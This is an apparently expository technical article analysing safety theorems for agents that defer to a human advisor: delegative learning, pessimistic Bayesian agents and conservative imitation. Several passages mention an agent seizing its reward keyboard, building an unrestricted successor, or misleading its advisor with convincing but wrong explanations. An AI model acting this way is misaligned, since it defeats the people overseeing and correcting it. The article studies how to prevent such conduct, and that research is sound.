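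The information-theoretic arguments in the proof require an exact posterior, but the agent's weights are no longer one once it discards a hypothesis. Kosoy therefore imagines a second world in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis if the agent is about to discard it. In that world, the agent never discards the true hypothesis and its weights are exact. The two worlds differ only if the signal is needed, so any bound proved for the imaginary world also holds in the real one with an added error of order ηN.

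### Why delegations run out

The agent delegates in two kinds of situation, and in both the advisor's choice tells it something.

In the first case, the agent is following a hypothesis under which the advisor takes the recommended action with probability above ε, while under another surviving hypothesis the advisor never takes it. Both hypotheses have a weight of at least η. If the advisor takes the action, that refutes the second hypothesis; otherwise, the first hypothesis loses weight.

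In the second case, the agent has discarded the hypothesis it was following, and for each action there is a surviving hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it. Whatever the advisor does then refutes at least one hypothesis outright, so this can happen at most N−1 times before only the true hypothesis is left.

Kosoy proves that each delegation yields on average at least

η · ln(1 + ε(1−ε)^(1/ε−1))

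nats of information about which hypothesis is true. For small ε this is about ηε/e. As in the soft-maximum proof, the initial uncertainty of ln N nats limits the total, so the expected number of delegations, over all time, is of order

ln N / (ηε).

For ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the initial uncertainty is 2.3 nats and a delegation yields at least 0.00038 nats. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most about 6,100, or 2,300 if one leaves out the constant.

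The actual number of delegations may be far lower. Suppose each of the ten hypotheses has a different optimal action, which is fatal under all the others, and the advisor takes the right one 10% of the time and otherwise idles. The agent delegates until it sees the advisor take one of these actions, which identifies the true hypothesis after ten delegations on average. The factor 1/η in the cap comes from the least informative delegation possible, and Kosoy gives no matching lower bound.

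### The price of a lower risk

The same threshold controls both quantities. Here are the values for N = 10 and ε = 0.1:

| η | Risk of discarding the truth | Delegations, constant omitted | Delegations, with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 2,300 | 6,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 23,000 | 61,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09% | 230,000 | 610,000 |

The product of the bound on risk and the cap on delegations doesn't depend on η. Without the constant, it is (N−1)·ln N/ε, or about 207 here. Every tenfold cut in the bound on risk therefore requires a tenfold increase in the cap on delegations, and a risk of one in a million would require a cap of about 207 million. The product also rises with the number of hypotheses. With N = 100 and the same ε, it is about 4,600.

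All these figures are averages over the agent's N hypotheses, each treated as equally likely to be true. Under any single hypothesis, the risk and the expected number of delegations can each be up to N times as large, because that hypothesis could account for the whole total. The worst-case risk is then 90% for η = 0.01 and 9% for η = 0.001. Keeping the risk below 1% whichever hypothesis is true requires η = 0.0001, which allows 230,000 delegations on average and 2.3 million in the worst case.

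### The regret theorem

The agent must also learn to collect reward. Let H = 1/(1−γ) be the horizon, |A| the number of actions, and r the most that a recoverable mistake can cost, measured roughly in steps' worth of reward and averaged over the hypotheses. Theorem 1 of Kosoy then bounds the regret, as a fraction of the total value and averaged over the hypotheses, by a constant C times

ηN + r/ℓ + √(ℓ·ln N/(ηH)) + ℓ·ln N·(1/ε + |A|)/(η²H).

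It assumes a horizon long enough for the long-run optimal actions to be optimal.

The value of r depends on how fast the influence of the starting state fades. If the agent follows an optimal policy in an environment that doesn't cycle, and this influence shrinks by 10% per step, Kosoy estimates that r is at most 20.

The four terms have separate causes. The first comes from discarding the true hypothesis.

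The second loss comes from changing plans. At the end of an interval, the agent may be in a worse position than an optimal agent would be, but it can recover with a loss of about r units of reward. There are about H/ℓ intervals within the horizon, so the total loss is rH/ℓ, or a fraction r/ℓ of the value.

The third comes from following a wrong hypothesis. The agent loses reward only if the resulting plan earns less than the right one would, and in that case the rewards carry information about which hypothesis is true. The agent has only ln N nats to learn, so it can't keep losing reward this way.

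The fourth comes from delegating, since one delegated step can disrupt the plan for a whole interval of ℓ steps, so the proof multiplies the number of delegations by ℓ. The extra 1/η appears because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the chance of drawing it can be as low as η.

A short interval reduces the third and fourth terms but increases the second. Kosoy balances them by letting η shrink as H^(−1/4) and ℓ grow as H^(1/4), which gives Corollary 1. For every hypothesis on the list, not just on average,

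regret ≤ C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (r+1) / H)^(1/4).

Normalized regret is thus of order (1−γ)^(1/4), and total regret is of order H^(3/4), slightly worse than the H^(2/3) possible with a soft-maximum advisor whose β grows in proportion to H. The number of delegations grows as H^(1/4), so the fraction of steps on which the agent delegates approaches zero as H grows.

The bound is useful only at enormous horizons. With N = 10, ε = 0.1, two actions, r = 20 and a horizon of a trillion steps, Kosoy's formulas give η = 0.0016 and intervals of about 1,350 steps. Without the constant C, the terms are then:

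| Source of regret | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the truth | ηN | 1.6% |
| Changing plans | r/ℓ | 1.5% |
| Following a wrong hypothesis | √(ℓ·ln N/(ηH)) | 0.14% |
| Delegating | ℓ·ln N·(1/ε + \|A\|)/(η²H) | 1.6% |

The total is 4.7% on average and up to 47% in the worst case. With a horizon of only 100 million steps, the average rises to 47% and the worst-case bound is useless.

These settings minimize regret, but they leave an average risk of 1.4% that the agent discards the true hypothesis. A designer could lower this risk to 0.09% by setting η = 0.0001, but the agent would then delegate more. The average regret bound would also rise from 4.7% to about 47%, even with the best choice of ℓ (about 85 steps), because the fourth term contains 1/η².

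The parameters depend on the horizon, so the designer must choose the horizon in advance. The same algorithm can't run indefinitely and keep improving its guarantee. The 2017 version extends to an infinite list of hypotheses, but again no single rate covers them all.

### An advisor that is almost sane

Every real advisor has some chance of taking a fatal action. In the 2021 discussion with Cohen, Kosoy said it would be straightforward to let the advisor take unsafe actions with some probability δ, provided δ is far below ε. The agent could then still distinguish the advisor's deliberate actions from its accidental ones. She was sure the agent's risk would be related to the advisor's, but she hadn't derived the relation because she had worked out the details only for an advisor that never errs.

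A rough version follows from the bounds above. Suppose the agent acts alone only when every surviving hypothesis gives the advisor a probability greater than δ of taking the same action. While the true hypothesis survives, the agent's own actions are still safe. The advisor can err during a delegation, with probability at most δ each time. If the cap on delegations still holds up to a constant, the total risk over all time is at most about

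η(N−1) + δ·ln N/(ηε).

A smaller η reduces the first term and increases the second. At the best η, the total is

2·√(δ·(N−1)·ln N/ε).

With N = 10, ε = 0.1 and an advisor that errs once in 10⁹ steps, this comes to 0.09%, with about 455,000 delegations. An agent that always deferred to the same advisor would pass that level of risk after about 910,000 steps, and its risk would keep rising. With an advisor that errs once in a million steps, the sketch gives 2.9%.

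The agent's risk grows as the square root of the advisor's, so halving the agent's risk requires cutting the advisor's to a quarter. The agent's risk is still not a fixed multiple of the advisor's, but under the soft-maximum bound the designer had to square the advisor's risk to halve the agent's. The sketch is not a theorem. It leaves out constants and averages over hypotheses, and the designer needs to know δ.

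The designer also needs to know ε to choose the best η. As with β, Kosoy suggested that a designer who doesn't know ε could assume a value that depends on the horizon, in this case one that shrinks more slowly than 1/H. This is consistent with Corollary 1, where regret goes to zero as long as εH goes to infinity.

### Dangers that strike while the agent waits

Idling is harmless only if nothing bad is about to happen. Suppose a building is on fire and has a small chance of collapsing on every step. Each step of delay then lowers the expected long-run value, so by definition every action except the best response enters a trap. A sane advisor would have to respond optimally every time, and such an advisor would have little need for the agent.

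*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* acknowledges that the requirement is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". Kosoy ultimately wants a theory of AI systems that prevent catastrophes their operators could not prevent, and her main example is a system that has to stop other, harmful AI systems.

She therefore extended the theorem. Each hypothesis now divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. In safe states the advisor must be sane, as before. In dangerous states, the catastrophe can strike or the advisor can act arbitrarily, with probability up to δ per step. The rest of the time, the advisor must behave as a sane advisor would if the catastrophe could not strike. It may delay, but it must keep the safe states reachable and take the best action with probability above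 ε.

Let m be the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to reach safety. The proof first removes the catastrophe from every hypothesis and applies the ordinary theorem, which gives a total regret of order m^(1/4)·H^(3/4) steps. In this modified problem time spent in danger counts as lost reward, so the agent stays in danger for at most about

m + m^(1/4)·H^(3/4)

steps. Multiplying by δ bounds the probability that the catastrophe strikes in the meantime. When H is much larger than m, the second term dominates. If the danger is also likely to strike within the horizon, the agent's overall regret is then of order

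δ·m^(1/4)·H^(3/4).

With H = 10¹², m = 10 and δ = 10⁻¹¹, this is 1.8%, ignoring constants and the dependence on N and ε. An advisor that never reached safety would have about a 0.005% chance of surviving that horizon. The theorem is useful only when δ is roughly between 1/H and H^(−3/4). Well below that range, the catastrophe probably won't happen anyway, and well above it, the bound exceeds 1.

Kosoy's example is a lock with an n-digit binary code. The agent and the advisor can type 0, type 1 or erase a digit, and once n digits are entered, typing another submits the code. The right code leads to safety and a wrong one to catastrophe. Until one of them submits the right code, catastrophe also occurs with probability n⁻⁵ on every step.

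The advisor types and erases at random, but it recognizes a complete code. It submits a right code with probability ε and a wrong one with probability only n⁻⁵. On its own, it needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to find the right code. For n = 40, this is about a trillion steps, but the catastrophe happens after about 100 million steps on average.

The agent can type a candidate code and delegate to find out whether the advisor will submit it. Over a horizon of n⁶ steps, the agent's probability of catastrophe is of order n^(−1/4), while the advisor's approaches 1. But the agent's bound falls slowly. Ignoring constant factors, it is 40% at n = 40 and reaches 10% only at n = 10,000.

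The example is more modest than it looks because the agent starts with a shortlist of N candidate codes that includes the right one, and N stays fixed as the codes get longer. The advisor has to search among all 2ⁿ codes. If the agent also had to consider every possible code, N would be 2ⁿ, and a bound that grows with N as fast as the one in Corollary 1 would be useless. The theorem takes the agent's prior knowledge as given and shows that, when this knowledge narrows the search, an advisor who can recognize a solution but not find one can safely supervise the agent.

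### Could anyone be this advisor?

A reader objected to the assumption that an advisor can avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take optimal ones. The advisor would have to judge the agent's plans and the world model behind them well, and it might be that no person could do this for a very capable agent.

Each action the agent takes is one the advisor might take, but the agent can combine these actions into a plan that the advisor would almost never carry out. The advisor in the lock example presses each key a third of the time, so every key the agent presses while entering a code is an ordinary one. Yet the advisor would enter a given 40-digit code correctly only about once in 10¹⁹ attempts. When the agent delegates partway through such a plan, the advisor faces a situation that it didn't create and may not understand, but the definition of sanity still applies because it covers every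 state.

Kosoy accepted part of the objection. She said people may act sensibly when left to themselves, but it isn't reasonable to assume they will when they take over from an AI system in the middle of a task. Even if the agent behaved exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor wouldn't know the reasoning behind the steps so far and couldn't carry on from there.

As a remedy, she proposes that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning as it works, with the diary counted as part of the environment. An agent that takes only actions the advisor might take would then have to keep a diary too, which the advisor could read before taking over.

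The reader answered with the case of an agent building a nuclear reactor for an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. The agent could explain the plan in the diary, but then the proposal amounts to transparency (letting people inspect the agent's reasoning), which is itself a hard problem. Kosoy replied that the agent would become transparent without a separately designed technique, because an advisor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either.

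This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the advisor lacks information, but it doesn't deal with explanations that are convincing and wrong. An advisor that would go ahead with a fatal plan after reading such an explanation isn't sane in that state, so the theorem no longer applies. The diary therefore replaces the assumption that the advisor understands every situation with the assumption that no text the agent might write could mislead the advisor. Kosoy also assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world, and she said a formal analysis of the idea was still to be done.

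Another reader asked whether the scheme is any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy said that the current version is more or less a way to do such a review with less work. She has also suggested judging the advisor's sanity by the advisor's own beliefs, as in the second version of her soft-maximum theorem, but here that would require a theory of environments that the agent only partly observes.

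## A pessimistic agent that avoids causing anything for the first time

Kosoy's agents need an advisor whose mistakes follow a particular pattern. Cohen and Hutter prove a safety theorem that puts no condition on the advisor. Their agent assumes the worst about anything that has never happened before. If a sufficiently simple event happens for the first time, the advisor probably chose the action that caused it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it in advance.

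### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a countable list of world-models and updates their weights in the usual way. On each step, it then plans as follows:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight.
2. Starting from the top, it adds models to a shortlist until their combined weight exceeds β.
3. It works out each policy's expected discounted reward under every model on the shortlist, and takes the lowest figure as the policy's pessimistic value.
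4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. It is unrelated to the soft-maximum advisor's β, which measured how strongly the advisor preferred better actions.

Suppose the agent is choosing between a new plan and its usual one, and three models hold 98% of the posterior:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of the new plan | Value of the usual plan |
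|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 8% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.85, the shortlist contains only A and B, and the agent picks the new plan. With β = 0.95, the shortlist also contains C, so the new plan's pessimistic value falls to 0.1 and the agent sticks with its usual plan, although the new one is much better on average.

Cohen and Hutter offer an informal reason to want such an agent. A capable agent might think its rewards reflect how satisfied its operators are, or that they equal whatever number someone types on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which explanation is right. If both explanations are on a pessimistic agent's shortlist, it can't value that plan more highly than the plan's value under the first explanation, which is presumably low because the operators would be unhappy. In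 the forum post announcing their paper, Cohen guessed that this effect needs a much lower β than the safety theorem does.

### When the agent defers

A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it depends on the advisor to show it better policies. It keeps a second posterior, over models of the advisor's policy. On each step it computes three numbers:

- X is the value of one advisor-model in one world-model, both drawn at random according to their posterior weights.
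- Y is the highest pessimistic value of any policy.
- Z is a fresh random number above zero, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

With this choice of Z, the agent defers 15% of the time when X exceeds Y by 0.3, and 50% of the time when X exceeds Y by almost 1, the largest possible gap. The theory allows other distributions, as long as Z can come arbitrarily close to zero and can also exceed 1. Values near zero give the agent some chance of deferring whenever the advisor looks even slightly better, and values above 1 give it some chance of acting alone.

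The condition Y = 0 matters more for safety. It means every policy earns nothing in at least one world on the shortlist, so the agent has no plan it can accept and hands over control.

Cohen and Hutter also assume that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. This ensures that Y is zero on only finitely many steps. Otherwise, Y could stay at zero and the agent might defer forever. If the assumption were false, the performance results might not hold, but the safety theorem still would.

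### The theorem on unprecedented events

An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and E happens when the latest action completes one of them. Theorem 11 of Cohen and Hutter states that

P(the agent's own action ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1−β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ, and c_E is a positive constant that tends to be smaller for more complicated events. The bound doesn't contain the horizon, so it covers the agent's whole existence.

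The theorem requires the list of world-models to contain every model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory. A computer must also be able to recognise E within a slightly stricter limit. For example, if the limit is polynomial time (computing time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps), the theorem covers every event that a computer can recognise in polynomial time. The designers need to know only roughly how hard the event is to recognise.

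Delayed effects need care. Suppose the agent lights a fuse and a bomb explodes five steps later. If E is the explosion, no action can prevent it on the step when it happens, so the agent can defer on that step and satisfy the theorem. Pessimism still discourages lighting the fuse, because with γ = 0.99 the five remaining steps are worth at most 4.9% of full value, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Cohen's answer was that "taking an action that will probably cause E" is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to it directly. However, that event may be much harder to recognise than E, and may fall outside the computing limit. His own example of an event to avoid, "Everyone is probably about to be dead," has this form.

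### The proof

The proof centres on a world-model μ_E that matches the true environment μ exactly until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. The agent's list of world-models includes μ_E because running it requires only running the true model and checking for E at each step. The constant c_E is the ratio of prior weights w(μ_E)/w(μ).

Until E happens, the truth and the copy assign the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayesian updating therefore multiplies both weights by the same factors, so the copy's posterior weight stays exactly c_E times the truth's.

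Now suppose the copy's weight is above 1−β. The models left off the shortlist have a combined weight below 1−β, so the copy is on the shortlist. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, Y = 0 and the agent defers. The agent doesn't cause E in either case.

The agent can therefore be the first to cause E only if the copy's weight has fallen to 1−β or below, which means the true model's weight has fallen to (1−β)/c_E or below. The remaining step is to show that the true model's weight is unlikely to fall that far.

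Let w be the truth's current weight. When the agent makes an observation x, the inverse weight 1/w is multiplied by ξ(x)/μ(x), where μ(x) is the probability of x under the truth and ξ(x) is its average probability under all the models, weighted by the posterior. Since the observations really do come from μ, the expected value of this factor is

Σ μ(x) · ξ(x)/μ(x) = Σ ξ(x) = 1.

The inverse weight is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. For example, suppose two models start with weights of 50% each, and the true model gives an observation a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. The true model's inverse weight starts at 2. It falls to 4/3 if the observation occurs and rises to 8 if it doesn't, so its expected next value is 0.9 × 4/3 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.

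Doob's martingale inequality states that a non-negative martingale has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. We can see why by treating the martingale as a share price. A gambler buys one share and sells it if the price ever reaches c times what they paid. If that happens with probability P, the gambler on average gets back at least P·c times what they paid. No strategy makes an expected profit when the price is a martingale that can't go below zero, so P·c is at most 1.

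The probability that the truth's weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is thus at most 1/c. Falling from w(μ) to (1−β)/c_E means shrinking to a fraction (1−β)/(c_E·w(μ)) of the starting value, so the probability of this is at most that fraction, which is the bound in the theorem.

The proof gives slightly more than the theorem. If the truth's weight never falls below the level needed for one event, it never falls below the level needed for any event with a larger c_E. A single 1% risk therefore covers all these events, so the designers don't have to add up a separate risk for each.

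The inequality also lowers the upper bound on the risk that Kosoy's agent with a sane advisor discards the true hypothesis. With ten equally weighted hypotheses and a discard threshold of 1%, the bound falls from 90% to 10%. The argument reappears in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which is about an oracle that estimates risk.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ and c_E is 10⁻³. To keep the risk below 1%, the designers need

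1−β = 0.01 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹¹.

The shortlist must then hold all but one part in 100 billion of the posterior.

Even this example assumes a very simple world. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, a weight of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a description of only 20 bits. If the description took 1,000 bits, w(μ) would be about 10⁻³⁰¹ and 1−β would have to be about 10⁻³⁰⁶.

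Cohen and Hutter point out a way to improve w(μ). The advisor can control the first N steps, and the posterior at the end of that period then serves as the agent's prior. If the truth's weight has risen to one half by then, the requirement is far less extreme:

| w(μ) | c_E | 1−β for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

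Watching the advisor can't improve c_E, because the truth and its copy make identical predictions until E happens. For the same reason, the truth can't gain weight relative to any other model that makes the same predictions about everything the advisor does. The designers also have to choose β without knowing w(μ) or c_E, so they need a reliable lower bound on each.

A high β also delays the point at which the agent starts to act. For example, the event "this is step 1,000,000" has never happened before and is easy to recognise, and every action on that step causes it. If the matching copy of the world is on the shortlist, every policy has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent must defer. The same applies to every other step number. Under the prior that halves with each bit, c_E for step t is roughly 1/(t·(log₂ t)²), because specifying t takes about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t bits. With 1−β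 = 10⁻¹¹, and a weight for the truth that soon rises to one half, the agent defers on every step up to about the 70 millionth. This estimate leaves out a constant factor that depends on the details of the prior. If 1−β is ten times smaller, the period is about eight times longer.

Cohen expected something like this. He wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and that he didn't know how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, who summarized Cohen and Hutter's paper for the Alignment Newsletter, thought the same criticism applied to other methods that try to prevent catastrophes without knowing what people value. It isn't clear that any of them can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

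### After the first occurrence

The theorem protects only against events that have never happened. If the advisor causes E once and rewards continue, they refute the copy μ_E, whose weight drops to zero. Nothing in the theorem then prevents the agent from causing E as often as it likes. A driving instructor who runs one red light has removed the protection against running red lights. (The designers could treat "E happens a second time" as an event in its own right, but it is more complicated and so has a smaller c_E.)

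The theorem also doesn't cover the risk that the advisor causes E during a query. As with an almost sane advisor, that risk grows with the number of queries. Cohen and Hutter have no numerical bound on the number of queries, so they have no numerical bound on the total risk unless the advisor never causes E.

### Actions the advisor would never take

The protection can't lapse when E is the event that someone takes an action to which the advisor would assign probability zero. The advisor can't cause this event, and the agent probably won't be the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. The probability that the agent ever takes such an action therefore goes to zero as β approaches 1.

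Kosoy designed her agent for a sane advisor to have a similar property by making it check every action against its models of the advisor. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, the property follows from pessimism about rewards, and the proof doesn't use the agent's beliefs about the advisor.

The corollary still requires that a computer can determine, within the time limit, whether the advisor's probability for an action is zero. That may be possible if the advisor is a program, but for a human advisor it would take an extremely good model of the person. If the person might press any key by accident, no action has a probability of exactly zero, so the corollary provides no protection.

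Cohen and Hutter show in a second corollary that, with the same probability as in the main theorem, any plan has a pessimistic value of zero from the moment it first causes E. The agent therefore has no incentive to cause E to get more reward. Such incentives are a common worry with agents that might benefit from gaining power or resources.

### The coin-flip example

An agent can be very pessimistic and still be distinguishable from its advisor. Cohen and Hutter show this with an example in which heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The advisor chooses between these two actions by flipping a fair coin at every step, so its average reward is 3/4.

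They prove that, at any level of pessimism, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by some margin, with probability 1. This follows because the value of the agent's policy, measured from any step, must eventually be at least the advisor's 3/4. An agent that alternated between the two actions would fall short whenever it was about to choose tails. With γ = 0.9, its value at those steps would be only 0.737. The agent therefore has to make up the difference with extra heads after choosing tails.

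Suppose an observer is undecided about whether the choices come from a fair coin or from one with a small bias towards heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the advisor made every choice, the probability of E would be at most 2%, by the same martingale argument as before. When the agent is in charge, E happens with probability 1.

This is compatible with the safety theorem. If β is close enough to 1, the agent probably doesn't make the choice that completes E. So it probably brings the observer almost to certainty, and the advisor then supplies the last heads during a query. The theorem limits the chance that the agent takes the final step, but an event that is rare under the advisor can still become certain. Bounding the probability of such events requires a different agent that imitates the advisor. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization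 and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) develops this agent alongside the pessimistic one.

### Learning without a deadline

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the advisor's, to within any margin, and the probability that the agent queries the advisor goes to zero. Both results assume that the advisor's true policy is among the agent's advisor-models, and neither includes a convergence rate.

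An agent can keep querying forever even if its query probability goes to zero. If the probability on step t were 1/√t, for example, the agent would make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million, and it would never stop. Shah's summary states that the agent makes only finitely many queries, which is more than the theorem establishes.

The proof shows why a rate is hard to get. Suppose the advisor's policy kept looking better than the agent's own by some fixed margin. Each time, the agent would have some chance of deferring for k steps in a row. After enough of these runs, it would know what the advisor's policy earns over k steps and would have adopted any advantage. Any remaining advantage would have to come more than k steps ahead, where discounting limits it to γᵏ. For large enough k, this is smaller than the margin, a contradiction.

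With γ = 0.99, γᵏ takes 459 steps to fall below 1%. If the agent deferred half the time, a run of 459 deferrals would happen about once in 10¹³⁸ attempts. The agent may well learn much faster than this, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy.

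### A successor with finite rates

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler agent that does have rates. Instead of using a shortlist, it maximizes ordinary expected reward, averaged over all its world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the models allow for rewards as low as −L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, trying anything new can, under its models, raise its reward only a little but could lower it a great deal.

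This agent defers to an advisor whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or lower. It also explores: on step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it hands control to the advisor for about ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. These long uninterrupted runs replace the chance streaks of exploration that the earlier proof relied on.

Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes E before an advisor does. This holds with certainty, and the condition no longer includes w(μ). A larger L extends the guarantee to later occurrences of E. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, an advisor must cause each of the first 36 occurrences.

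The weight w(μ) now affects the number of queries. Over all time, the expected number of safety deferrals is at most

L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w(μ)).

With L = 10⁶, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1.4 billion. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L the designers need. Exploration takes at most T^(2/3)·ln T/(4(1−γ)) of the first T steps. For the same γ, this bound is about half of the first billion steps and 7% of the first trillion. The number of steps on which an advisor would do better by a fixed margin grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3).

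Neither agent can tell good new results from bad ones, so if a result is simple to describe but no advisor could achieve it, the agent can't be the first to achieve it, even if it would be good. Ebtekar and Cohen also worry that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that an advisor who later took control might be unable to stop it. Like Kosoy, they note that an advisor may have to take over in a situation it didn't create.

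### Replacing the ideal with something computable

No one could run Cohen and Hutter's agent as they define it, except with a very simple list of models. The posterior involves an infinite sum, but their algorithm computes only as many terms as it needs. Planning is harder, because the algorithm examines every possible future up to its horizon. With two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible outcomes, so 459 steps have about 10⁴¹⁴ possible futures. Cohen suggested approximating the worst case with an adversary that takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts that the plan will go badly.

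Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how guarantees of this kind change when a trained predictor replaces the exact Bayesian average. A predictor can be very accurate on average over its training environments and still be badly wrong in a rare one. If the average training error is a millionth of a bit, the error in an environment with a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ can be about one bit, and larger if the agent takes actions that were rare in training. Suwandi also gives a counterexample showing that an approximate agent can agree with the ideal agent about when to defer and still fail to avoid the same events.

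Training also does not constrain predictions about situations that never occur in the data, and the proof of Theorem 11 depends on such a prediction. The copy μ_E differs from the true environment only after E has happened. If E never happens in the training data, a network can match the ideal predictor on all of that data and still predict full reward after E.

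## Imitating an advisor without making rare events likely

An event that is rare under the advisor can become certain under Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, because that agent shifts towards whatever earns more reward. An imitator ignores reward and tries only to choose each action as often as the advisor would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) bounds the probability of any event under such an imitator in terms of its probability under the advisor.

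Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash. Without restarts, one mistake can put the imitator in a situation the advisor would never have created, where what the imitator has learned may not apply. The 2022 theorems hold without restarts, even when the environment and the advisor's policy depend on the whole history.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

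The imitator starts with a countable list of policies that the advisor might be following, each with a prior weight. It needs no world-model. On each step:

1. It ranks the policies by posterior weight, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on.
2. It puts the nth policy in a top set if wₙ ≥ α·(w₁ + … + wₙ).
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action itself with that probability.
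4. It queries with the probability left over, θ = 1 − (the sum of these lowest probabilities).
5. After a query, and only then, it updates the weights on the advisor's action.

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller α lets more policies into the set. The set never holds more than 1/α policies, because the nth policy has at most 1/n of the total weight of the first n.

Suppose two policies are in the set, the advisor's true policy and one rival:

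| Action | True policy | Rival | Imitator acts alone | Advisor acts in a query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 56% |
| Alternative | 39.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% | 3.99% | 43.89% |
| Fatal | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |

The lowest probabilities sum to 90%, so θ is 10%. The fatal action becomes a tenth more likely than under the advisor.

### The factor 1 + θ

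A tenth is the most that any action can gain in this example. Let d(a) be the probability that the advisor takes action a, and i(a) the probability that the imitator takes it unaided. If the true policy is in the top set, i(a) is a minimum over a set that includes the truth, so i(a) ≤ d(a). Queries add θ·d(a), and the combined probability is

i(a) + θ·d(a) ≤ (1 + θ)·d(a).

The paper's proof rests on exactly this inequality. It holds whatever the rival policies are.

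The imitator's probability of any history is at most the advisor's probability multiplied by the factors (1 + θ) from every step. The product of these factors is at most e raised to the sum of the query probabilities. If that sum is 0.7, an event can be about twice as likely under the imitator as under the advisor. If it is 5, the event can be about 150 times as likely, and if it is 20, nearly 500 million times.

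The same sequence of actions and observations can arise with different records of whether the agent or the advisor chose each action, and θ depends on that record. The proof handles this by removing one step at a time from the end of the history and summing over both possibilities for who chose each action.

The multiplication also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the advisor reacts to who chose the earlier actions. In the paper's forum discussion, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy doubted that this condition would hold, because an action by a person differs physically from the same action by a machine, and something might exploit the difference.

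All of this depends on the true policy staying in the set, which includes every policy with a posterior weight above α. If the true policy has prior weight w, the martingale argument used for the pessimistic agent shows that the probability of its posterior weight ever falling to α is at most α/w. The designers therefore need to set α well below w, and the paper suggests a few orders of magnitude.

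### How often the imitator queries

Theorem 1 limits the expected sum, over all time, of the cubes of the query probabilities:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A|·(24/w + 12)/α³

and |A| is the number of actions.

The query probability is cubed because the imitator learns only from queries. When the policies in the set disagree enough to produce a query probability of θ, their squared errors are at least θ²/|A|. The imitator gets evidence against them only when it queries, which adds another factor of θ. The factor 1/α³ has two sources. The proof first shows that the weighted average of the top n policies converges to the truth. A single policy may contribute as little as a fraction α of that average, so bounding its squared error introduces a factor of 1/α². Summing over as many as 1/α policies adds another factor of 1/α.

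The theorem doesn't cap the total number of queries. If the query probability on step t were t^(−0.34), the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would make about 14,000 queries in the first million steps and would never stop. For a given sum of cubes, the plain sum is largest when the queries are spread evenly, so

expected queries in T steps ≤ s^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

(A one-paragraph summary of the proof in the paper gives the growth as T², but the derivation itself gives T^(2/3).)

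This cap is less than T only when T is greater than s. For example, if there are two actions, the true policy already has half the weight, and α = 0.005, then the true policy leaves the set with probability at most 1%, and s is 960 million. The cap therefore allows a query on every one of the first 960 million steps. After a trillion steps, the cap is about 10% of the steps.

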